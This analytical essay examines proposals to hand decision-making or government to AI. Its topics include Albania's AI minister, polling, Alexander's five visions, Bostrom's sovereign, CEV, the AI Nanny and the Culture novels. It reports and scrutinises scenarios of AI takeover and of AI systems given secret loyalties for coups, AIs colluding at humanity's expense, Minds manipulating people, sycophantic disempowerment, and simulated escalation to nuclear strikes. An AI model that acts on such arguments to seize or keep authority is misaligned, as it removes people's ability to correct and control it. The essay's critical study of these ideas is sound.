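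For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of harmful deference, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Two of the co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.) The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act in ways that did not fit their values. An example of the last is sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it and regretting it afterwards.

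The classifier found a severe risk of false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. The last rate amounts to about 250 conversations in the sample, but a service with hundreds of millions of conversations a week would have tens of thousands a week. Milder cases occurred in roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. The classifier mostly measured risk rather than harm, because Anthropic usually could not see what users did next.

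Users rated conversations with potential for disempowerment higher than average, so a company that trains its model to please users will tend to get more of this behaviour. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not say why, and the mix of users may have changed. The figures come from a company that studied its own product with its own model, and other companies have not published comparable ones.

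This research shows how people might stop making real decisions while keeping the power to make them. It doesn't show people giving up authority for good, since the participants and users could stop consulting the AI at any time. In the experiments, they also often had no particular reason to distrust the machine.

### Heads of government and an AI "minister"

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not share sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," and warned that relying on AI for simple questions could lead to overconfidence.

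Kristersson was describing advice that he could ignore. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, was also free to ignore what ChatGPT told him. He had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to records that *New Scientist* obtained in March 2025 under freedom of information law. Most ministers' questions to chatbots never become public, so these two cases are weak evidence of how common the habit is or how often the answers affect policy.

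Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a member of his cabinet. According to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), Diella began as a digital assistant on the government's online services portal, and Rama then assigned it to handle public procurement. He argued that AI would reduce corruption and nepotism by limiting human discretion over tenders. At a conference in Berlin the next month, he said, half in jest, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father."

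Even if Diella can't take bribes, it may still serve whoever configures it. In December 2025, the authorities put the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of offences including rigging tenders and taking bribes, according to the exiled Russian outlet Holod in *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026), which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. Neither had been formally charged when the report appeared in January. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up from the start to let dubious contracts through. There is no evidence that they did, but an outsider would find it hard to check.

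Some of the stranger news about Diella was wrong. Holod reports that Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, told a meeting that an AI minister in an EU country had been caught stealing. The story came from a Croatian satirical website, and Albania isn't in the EU. In January 2026 the Bulgarian outlet Actualno ran the headline *Виртуалната министърка на Албания се срина* ("Albania's virtual minister has collapsed") over an article about a power cut that stopped businesses from retrieving records of their electronic invoices.

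The actor Anila Bisha sued the government in February. She said she had agreed to lend her face and voice to the online assistant but not to a minister, and asked the court to suspend Diella until it ruled. The government called the lawsuit meaningless.

On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected an attempt by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees connected with Diella's appointment. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the lawmakers lost largely on procedural grounds, because they lacked standing and the disputed provisions had no independent constitutional effect. The judges also stated that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. Diella therefore kept the title of minister, but by the judges' reasoning the title carries none of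 a minister's legal powers. The president's original decree had made Rama responsible for the system. If Diella's assessments decide who wins contracts, Albania has delegated part of its procurement to AI, though people can still reverse that.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a vote on its board of directors in October 2025. The human directors can outvote it, but its vote can decide the outcome when they are evenly split.

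### What voters say they would accept

Polls on AI in government give very different results, largely because their questions describe different arrangements. In 2019, IE University in Madrid asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, it asked about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. The Pew Research Center, in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), asked how large a role AI should play in various activities, including deciding how to govern the country. In 2025, Rasmussen Reports asked likely American voters under 40 about giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank that warns against such proposals, sponsored that poll.

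| Survey | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | AI makes important national decisions | 25% of Europeans in favour |
| IE University, 2021 | Fewer parliamentarians, with AI in their seats | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Pew, 2025 | AI has some role in governing | About 60% of Americans want no role at all |
| Rasmussen, 2025 | AI controls most public policy | About 40% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 in favour |

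The first two rows do not show that support doubled in two years, because the surveys covered different sets of countries and the 2021 question combined two proposals. People who would like fewer politicians could say yes to it without caring much about the AI. Opinion in the 2021 survey also varied widely by country, with 66% of Spaniards in favour and 69% of Britons against.

The two American results are harder to reconcile. Young people are generally more open to AI, and Pew surveyed adults of all ages. The questions also differed. Pew offered "no role at all" as one choice on a scale, while Rasmussen asked whether people supported a proposal, and people tend to agree with proposals they haven't thought about. Respondents also give nothing up by saying yes. When the businessman Steve Endacott ran for the British parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve", promising to vote as an AI system and its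 users directed, he received 179 votes. Minor candidates usually do badly in British elections, so this doesn't measure support for AI rule either, but it is far less support than the half of Europeans found in polling.

Surveys also ask about trust, which is different from wanting AI to govern. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that regularly surveys people in dozens of countries, has found that they trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. People may trust a chatbot to answer a tax question honestly without wanting it to set tax rates. Similarly, many people trust their doctor more than their member of parliament, but few propose that doctors govern.

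In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and its results, though they thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. This fits the forecasting experiments, in which people accepted a model's judgement much more readily if they kept some control. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who have since used AI every day may see AI decision-making differently.

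### How common support for handover is in the industry

People who build AI have thought about handover more than most voters have, and some expect to see it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first part of a series on handoverism, reports the essayist Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies holds some version of the view. Teslo thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies.

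The evidence for this number is weak. Teslo relies on private conversations, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. Even a random sample would need about 350 people to measure a share of 35% to within five percentage points, and people who choose to discuss handover with her are not a random sample. "Some version" is also too broad, because it includes both people who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler and people who, like the laboratory employee she quotes, dislike the idea but see no alternative except extinction. Teslo may still be right that the belief is sincere and not marketing, because her sources had little to gain commercially from telling her privately that they expected to lose control.

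The venture capitalist Bill Gurley spread the term further on 16 November, when he wrote that many people in AI believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand over control. That phrase groups people who want a handover with people who only expect one. According to Parekh, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Brown is senior and spoke on the record, but he may expect a handoff without wanting one.

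Dean Ball's claim of a "silent consensus" is also hard to verify. In his lecture, which OpenAI published, he says people usually whisper the idea or only imply it. If he is right, a survey might miss the consensus, but outsiders also can't tell whether it exists. According to NDTV Profit, Ball told Axios that the idea was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and that some people, but not all, think it is good.

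Ball works for OpenAI, whose competitor Anthropic has much closer ties to AI safety circles. His position matches his employer's official one. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* lists as a guiding principle that human political, social and economic institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs. But the people Ball describes aren't all at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and thinks it is "easy to be against handoff in principle". In roon's view, betting on AI early has been the best predictor of success for organizations in recent decades, so they all end up handing more of themselves over to AI.

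### Axios's report on Anthropic

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that a willingness to surrender "some decision-making power" to AI is common inside Anthropic. It also reported that rival executives were pushing back. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. This goes much further than surrendering "some decision-making power", but it concerns fewer people.

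Axios also cited public documents and statements, including an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論 人間による制御の重要性を強調*, Axios also cited a February 2026 *New York Times* interview in which Amodei spoke favourably of leaving important decisions about life and safety to AI, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which mentions a future where superintelligent AI distributes economic resources.

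The essay supports Axios's case less than that suggests. Amodei was speculating about how people might make a living after AI had taken over most work. One possibility, which would give AI a great deal of power, was an economy of AI systems that gave resources to humans according to a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He listed others, warned that every option had many possible problems, and didn't recommend this one.

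Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI, and compared government by AI to autocracy, which he also rejects. He wrote that if he thought handing government to AI was a good idea, he would say so, since he had publicly defended many other unpopular views. He also accused unnamed AI executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else.

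Amodei's denial and Axios's report could both be true. Amodei wrote about his own views and didn't say what his employees think. He denied wanting to surrender free will, but an employee could agree with him and still want AI to run air traffic control. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff want to surrender some decisions, and critics called this a slippery slope towards losing free will.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had repeatedly called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 to lead alignment research at Anthropic, has also rejected the silent consensus, though Mowshowitz mentions this without giving Leike's reasons. Leike's is only one view, but it matters because he works on alignment, and the case for handover depends on solving it.

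### Rivals with something to sell

The companies in this argument compete for the same customers, staff and investors. In May 2026, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described their leaders as splitting into "warring camps" over the future of office work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation of close to $2 trillion and that OpenAI was preparing an offering at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic had been public for less than a week when Axios published its report on handover. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday.

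Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" in the original report mostly signals a claim that OpenAI often spreads. Rivals also had a political motive. According to Yeni Şafak, they privately worried that talk of ceding control would increase hostility to the whole industry. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, had already cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave humans dominion over the Earth.

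Sam Altman had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026), he said it would be hard to persuade people to accept even a cure for cancer if it meant losing all autonomy and control. But in 2025 he had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. The two positions are consistent, because running a company isn't governing a country and the company's owners could dismiss the AI. Amodei makes much the same distinction between specific tasks and government.

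Alexandr Wang of Meta, who rejected a "handover" outright, also criticized his own industry. Free Press Journal reports that he called it lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that building it safely is the only problem. He wants companies to leave the "default path", but he does not say whether Meta is on it. The position of Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, is less clear. He has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". NDTV Profit interprets this as a warning, while Parekh thinks Musk feared this future in 2015 and has since accepted it.

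All of these executives would have a commercial reason to publicly support human control even if they privately expected a handover, so their statements are better evidence of what they think the public wants to hear than of what they believe. The same caution applies to Axios's unnamed sources, because some of them may work for Anthropic's competitors.

### Reasons to doubt Amodei

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams rejects Amodei's denial. His suspicion is easier to check against Amodei's own record than against the views attributed to anonymous colleagues. Unwire.hk points out that Amodei's post didn't address two of his earlier remarks, the February interview about life and safety and a late 2024 prediction that AI systems would become leaders and give instructions to humans or other AIs. Parekh, who calls Amodei's position "ambiguous", adds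 that Amodei once named the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future. In the Culture, benevolent AI "Minds" run things and humans live well under their care.

These remarks show that Amodei has imagined AI in charge and found some versions attractive, but not that he plans to bring one about. A hospital could let AI decide how to treat patients, as the February remark would allow, without changing who governs the country. Someone can also predict that AIs will give people instructions and dislike the result. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei has also said publicly that people will often want to keep control even where an AI would decide better. Someone who simply believed that the most competent should rule would have no reason to say that.

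Mowshowitz compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest thing to a counterexample he found was a 2023 company slide, which he doubts had full corporate approval. He notes that readers are free to believe Amodei has been lying all along. Those who do have to judge him by what his company does, and that evidence is mixed. Amodei points out that Anthropic refused to let its models control autonomous weapons, even under threat of legal sanctions. But Anthropic has also delegated its own work to AI on a large scale. According to its stock market filing, which unwire.hk cites, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

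Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that even if Amodei sincerely wants AI to be under democratic control, he has already decided for everyone that it should be built, when a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it at all. The essay notes that Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for Claude, but the company itself decided whether and how to use their answers. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into those principles, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. In a September interview with CBS, he was open to joint oversight by several elected governments but expected this to take years, which may be longer than Anthropic has, given its own account of how fast its models are improving.

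## Forms that AI leadership could take and the case for them

People who oppose handing control to AI still have to decide what to do with a superintelligence that works as intended. In *AI #197*, his December 2026 newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people had said they opposed a handover, but that many had also realized how bad the known alternatives look once such a system exists. Defenders of handover have at least described some arrangements, which differ greatly in how much control they leave to people.

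### Alexander's five visions

In his October essay, Scott Alexander describes five arrangements and admits that the subject is close to science fiction. Parekh pictures the arrangements as positions on a slider from human government to God.

The mildest form is Kemalist AI. Alexander would train AI soldiers to be loyal to democracy itself, so that they refuse to help anyone overthrow it. Elected politicians would still decide everything else. The name recalls the Turkish army, which for decades saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. Alexander assumes that AI will replace human soldiers and that someone will have to command it. If the president does, he can stage a coup whenever he likes. Requiring several senior officials to agree, such as the president, the speaker and the top generals, doesn't solve this, because they could stage a coup together.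 A majority of voters could approve every order with private cryptographic keys, but Alexander doubts that any country would do this.

The AI would have to judge when an order threatens democracy, and the Turkish example isn't reassuring. The army removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980, each time claiming to save the republic, and the junta of 1960 had the deposed prime minister hanged. An army that can refuse a president's orders can also decide that he is no longer the president, while one that is too reluctant to refuse will obey a president who gradually dismantles elections by lawful means.

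Kemalist AI would protect democracy but would not improve the politicians. In President Claude, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office. Alexander imagines a 2028 election between JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, which cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with the reader more than the others do. He asks whether the reader would really vote against it. The AI would have the powers of a president, and if the rest of the constitution stayed in place, voters could replace it after four years. He thinks voters would be more tempted to elect it if human candidates started winning with AI-made propaganda and giving the proceeds to their friends.

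The thought experiment stipulates that the AI has good aims, but real voters would have to judge whether it does. A persuasive AI with bad aims would also seem honest and kind during a campaign, and the propaganda that Alexander fears could help it win. Voters would also need to know which version they were electing, because a company that can retrain Claude 10 mid-term can change the president's views without an election.

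The Parliament of Angels gives every citizen an AI representative. You might train yours by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a political pundit and the few points where you disagree with them. It then votes as you would if you were better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's AI, and you can override it and vote directly. Alexander wants to avoid both corrupt representatives and the main weakness of direct democracy, which is that voters have no time to read the bills. He gives the example of a Californian ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and, near the bottom of the text, gives $10 billion to whoever wrote it.

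An angel would easily catch that trick, but millions of angels might share one maker. Suppose 60% of voters use angels built on the same model, and a slight bias in that model flips 5% of their votes. That would move 3% of all votes from one side to the other and change the margin by six percentage points, more than the popular-vote margin in six of the seven US presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. Few users would notice, since 95% of the angels' votes would be unchanged.

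The Night Watchman takes its name from an old term for a minimal state, one that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Such an AI would hold overwhelming force but use it only to guard a few fixed boundaries, and people would decide everything within them. A reader's comment on *AI 161 Part 2* describes a similar future, in which a single superintelligence enforces hard limits, above all on building rival superintelligences, and leaves people plenty of freedom within them. This would suit people who distrust all rulers, even wise ones. However, enforcing even a few limits can require a great deal of power. To stop anyone from building a rival, the AI would have to know what every large data centre was doing. It would also have to settle what counts as harm, which people disagree about in cases ranging from factory smoke to abortion.

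The most extreme form of AI leadership would give a superintelligence the role of God. Alexander thinks that if a superintelligence had godlike wisdom and benevolence, the right prompt would be "Please arrange the universe as you see fit," a view that Zhou (2026) reports with dismay in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. The case for this prompt is that any more detailed instruction would carry the mistakes of the people who wrote it. After giving the prompt, people would decide only what the AI left to them, which might be a great deal, but they could not insist on it.

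*Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that describing AI as a god leaves out the information people most need. A real system would have an owner, a training process and a government with a view on both, but the prompt mentions none of them.

| Vision | What the AI decides | What people still decide | Problem it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether an order threatens democracy | All ordinary laws and policies | Coups by whoever commands AI soldiers | It removes a lawful government, or obeys an unlawful one |
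| President Claude | Everything a president decides | Who is president; laws | Corrupt or foolish leaders | Voters misjudge it, or its maker changes it in office |
| Parliament of Angels | How to vote and what to trade away | What to tell their angels; when to override them | Bad representatives and uninformed voters | Angels with one maker share one slant |
| Night Watchman | When somebody has crossed a boundary | Everything inside the boundaries | Domination by any person or machine | Somebody draws the boundaries badly, for good |
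| God | Everything | Whether to start it | Human error in the instructions | Its values are wrong and nobody can correct them |

These forms are listed roughly in order of increasing power, but the more powerful ones do not necessarily leave people less free. A citizen who wanted to be left alone might be freer under a Night Watchman than under an energetic President Claude.

### Oracle, genie and sovereign

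In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted AI systems by how they take instructions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own judgement to fulfil an open-ended mandate. A finance minister could ask an oracle what a tax would raise, order a genie to collect it, or tell a sovereign to keep the country prosperous and leave the decisions to it.

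An oracle looks safest, because people can keep it in a sealed room and compare its answers with those of other oracles. But Bostrom points out that it could make its operator very powerful and would do little to prevent foolish uses of that power. A genie has the same problem, though it could show a preview of what it was about to do. A sovereign is the hardest to build, since its makers may have only one chance to get its aims right, but once it is running, the operator can no longer hijack it.

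People who control a very powerful AI may misuse it, but if they give up control, the danger is that the AI's aims are mistaken. Alexander's visions reduce the first risk and increase the second. Kemalist AI does so only partly, because it leaves politicians in charge except where a coup is concerned.

### Acting on what people would want

A sovereign needs aims, and its makers could give it their own. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to avoid this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to LessWrong's reference page of the same name, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. It would do this for all of humanity and take its goals from any wishes these idealized people shared.

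In the standard example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. According to LessWrong, Fred would ask for B if he knew this, so B is what he really wants. The example is persuasive because Fred's goal is fixed and he lacks only a fact. Political disagreements are rarely so simple. A devout woman and her atheist brother may each be sure that the other would come to agree with them after enough study. To predict what wiser versions of them would want, the AI needs a standard of wisdom that somebody has to supply.

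In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky insists that the people who build such an AI should not directly impress their own values on it. He also writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. An AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes would be in that position with everyone. His best answer would be that people hate to be managed, so an accurate extrapolation would include their wish to be left alone.

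Zhou rejects the approach because he thinks each person is a coalition of conflicting wills, with no coherent volition to extrapolate. If he is right, the result would depend on which of a person's wills the AI chose to strengthen. But he probably overstates the conflict. Almost nobody would want their children to die of malaria, however long they reflected. Everyone may share only a few such wishes, and an AI that acted only on those would look much more like the Night Watchman than like God.

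Yudkowsky himself later advised against trying this with the first powerful AI anyone builds, because it is so complicated. In a 2012 paper, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" as a stopgap. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, and would have a worldwide surveillance network and an army of robots. Its makers would give it a strong aversion to changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would work to end disease and scarcity, block technologies that threatened its mission, and avoid any action that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

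The Nanny's purpose is to gain time, so Goertzel requires it to hand over control of the world within 200 years. Control would go to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people, so the plan only postpones the final handover. The Nanny would also have to remain modest for up to two centuries while holding more power than any government in history. People who had lived under it for eight generations might have trouble refusing the successor it recommended.

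### The Culture

Many proponents have in mind a less bureaucratic picture from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. According to Parekh, Elon Musk shares Amodei's admiration for the novels and calls them the best picture of a future with AI. In them, vast AIs called Minds run the starships and the artificial worlds on which most people live. There is no money and hardly any law. People live for centuries, change their bodies as they please, and can leave whenever they like. They vote on some large questions, but the Minds do nearly all the work of running society.

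*AI as Social Technology* lists the first of Banks's Culture novels among excellent fictional treatments of such futures, and notes that novelists usually take more care over complications than forecasters do. Banks takes this care in his later Culture novels too. In *The Player of Games*, the Culture's agents manipulate a bored champion into joining a contest meant to bring down an empire, and he learns how they did it only afterwards, if at all. In *Excession*, a group of Minds secretly provokes a war with a cruel civilization because they think it needs one. Other Minds object, and they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. The Culture's citizens depend on the Minds to restrain one another through disapproval, which the citizens could not enforce themselves.

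In *Look to Windward*, Banks explains why the Minds care about people. An AI built without any civilization's outlook promptly loses interest in the material world and leaves it, but the Minds stay because their makers gave them the Culture's values. The novels are no evidence that anyone can build such a Mind, since Banks could make his as kind as he liked. They do show that admirers hope for a comfortable life with many choices and few responsibilities.

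### Government as a service

Alexander first argues that people resist AI leaders because they see the state as an expression of the nation, whose leader should be one of their own. He prefers the liberal view that the state provides services, such as public order and redistribution, so that individuals can pursue their own goals. People happily automate other services, and if robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would use them. He thinks the same reasoning applies to a president, who is also supposed to be a public servant. Alexander adds that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama evidently didn't need a president who looked like them. They wanted ability and good character, and an AI might have more of both.

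This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to an AI leader only because it isn't human. But everyone agrees on what good rubbish collection looks like, whereas much of politics is about which services to provide. Suppose three voters have to decide how to spend a surplus. Ann prefers roads to schools and schools to a tax cut. Ben prefers schools to a tax cut and a tax cut to roads. Cara prefers a tax cut to roads and roads to schools. Majorities then prefer roads to schools, schools to a tax cut, and a tax cut to roads. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. An AI that knew all three voters perfectly and wanted only to serve them would still have to choose an option that two of them ranked below the same alternative.

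Human politicians face the same cycle and don't handle it especially well. The AI might find a fourth option, such as cheaper roads that leave money for a school, and the angels in Alexander's parliament would have thousands of hours to look for one. The argument is therefore strongest where a better administrator could make nearly everyone better off, for example by cutting waste in public purchasing, and weakest where one group has to lose. It also doesn't answer Amodei's objection, quoted in *Being Against Handoverism*, that nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency even if the efficiency is real.

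### A guardian against human tyrants

The argument for Kemalist AI starts from a point that Kulveit and colleagues also make, that workers and soldiers can't refuse a tyrant's orders once AI has replaced them. Alexander adds that a dictator with an AI army would then only have to win once, so the defenders of freedom would have to win every time. This argument doesn't depend on AI governing better than people.

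To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses AI forces to set up a permanent dictatorship. Democracy then has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. Now suppose a guardian would remove that risk for good, but has a 30% chance of turning out to be a tyrant itself. Over a period of 36 years or more, the guardian would carry a lower risk of tyranny than democracy.

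With the same numbers, waiting a year is worth the 1% risk of a coup if the extra research would cut the guardian's own risk from 30% to 29%. The calculation also includes the guardian's risk only once, when people switch it on. If people have to keep retraining it, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody corrupts it in the process, the guardian has no advantage.

The case for AI leadership depends most on who trains the AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people at an AI company or in a government could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the law impartially until they told it to seize power. Human soldiers have different backgrounds and opinions about the president, but one training run could shape every AI soldier at once. The economist Robin Hanson has a less dramatic worry, which Mowshowitz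 quotes in *AI #191*, that whenever AIs run something important, you have to wonder how their makers will respond when powerful people press them to bias the AIs.

The United States had a small version of this dispute in 2026. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recounts how Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its AI for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained of depending on one provider "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation."

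Both sides had a point. Anthropic is an unelected private company, which makes it an odd choice to protect democracy through a veto over military operations. But a Kemalist AI is supposed to restrain the armed forces, so their commanders shouldn't be the only ones who choose its values. Reason, a libertarian magazine, doesn't trust the government to control AI and wants developers to train it to respect liberty, while a socialist magazine would presumably want different training.

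One advantage of a guardian is that its training happens at known times and places, so rival parties, courts and foreign experts could all watch it. A president can abuse an obedient army on any day of his term, and the public may find out too late. But the guardian would need retraining when laws change or it makes a mistake. If a few people can retrain it, they have the power it was supposed to keep from everyone, while a mistake is permanent if nobody can. A country could require very broad agreement for any change, as the US constitution does when it asks three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. Hundreds of legislators would then have to join a conspiracy, which would make one much harder. Such a process would be too slow for commanding an army, but retraining should be rare. It would work only if outsiders could tell what the guardian had actually learned from its training.

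The argument also justifies less AI authority than some people who use it want. A guardian that stops coups needs the power to refuse orders, and perhaps to disarm somebody who gives the wrong ones, but it doesn't need the power to set tax rates. Somebody can accept everything Alexander says about AI soldiers and still oppose making Claude president.

### Agreements that rivals can rely on

Two governments that would both gain from an agreement often can't make one, because neither can bind itself to keep it later. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Each would win a war half the time and lose 10 by fighting it, so war is worth 40 to each, and an even split is better for both. Now suppose the second country's chance of victory will rise to 80% next year. War will then be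 worth 70 to it, so it will demand at least 70, leaving the first country with 30 at most. The second country would promise today to keep to the even split, but nobody could hold it to that. The first country therefore does better to attack now, while war is still worth 40 to it.

Software can sometimes make the promise that a government can't. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code. Each is written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. If a player rewrites his program to cheat, the two programs no longer match, so the other stops cooperating and he gains nothing by cheating. If AI systems had authority over both countries' armies and could inspect each other in this way, the two countries could agree on 50 and keep to it.

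Tennenholtz's programs are a few lines long, though. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. Each side would also have to verify that the system it inspected was the one controlling the missiles. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace and jointly design a successor to enforce it. The agreement holds, but it is a deal between the AIs at humanity's expense.

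An AI binds its government only if the government can't retrain it or switch it off when the agreement becomes inconvenient. The rival relies on the AI because the government has lost control of it, a drawback that proponents seldom mention. Both countries could get some of the benefit without losing control by training an AI inspector whose only task was to report violations. Either could still leave the agreement, but the other would know in time to respond. This would help with broken treaties, but not with Fearon's rising power, which can make its new demands openly.

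### Bad decisions under pressure

One argument for AI leadership is that leaders often make their most important decisions when they are tired, frightened and short of time, whereas an AI doesn't need sleep or face re-election and can consider many options quickly. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, provides good evidence for part of this argument, based on bail decisions by judges in New York City. In the paper's simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly by failures to appear in court, by up to 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more crime. Even a model that only imitated the judges did better than the judges themselves, which suggests that moods and distractions were making their decisions worse.

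But New York's judges decide hundreds of thousands of such cases, and the courts soon learn who failed to turn up. Nobody has a comparable record of nuclear crises. In September 1983, an automated Soviet satellite system mistakenly detected five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was under terrible pressure but correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. One case doesn't prove that people are better at this, and a more capable AI might well have reasoned as Petrov did. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models as national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, but researchers can still test newer ones only in simulations.

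Delegation could also create the time pressure it is meant to relieve. Petrov had minutes to think because missiles take about half an hour to cross the Arctic and the Soviet leadership was waiting for people to report. If one side lets an AI respond within seconds, the other has a reason to do the same, and a false alarm on either side could then start a war before anyone like Petrov had time to question it.

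## How anyone could know that an AI deserves to be trusted with power

Every arrangement that gives power to an AI requires people to tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one, preferably before they switch it on. Philosophers have a detailed theory of when to rely on someone else's judgement, but they developed it with weather forecasters and well-informed friends in mind rather than rulers.

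### The expert principle

The usual starting point is the expert principle, which philosophers also call Reflection. If you learn that an expert's probability for a claim is x, your own probability should become x:

P(claim | the expert's probability is x) = x

If you treat the weather service as an expert and it thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, you should think so too.

The principle breaks down when experts doubt themselves. Suppose you want to adopt the opinions of the best forecaster available, and one candidate is an AI that is 80% sure it is the best. If you suppose it is the best, you should be certain of that, but the principle tells you to copy all its opinions, including the 80%. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) looks for a rule that avoids this contradiction, since a little self-doubt is no reason to ignore an adviser. The paper also rejects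 a popular repair, because under it you could count as deferring to someone whose opinions you know always lean the wrong way.

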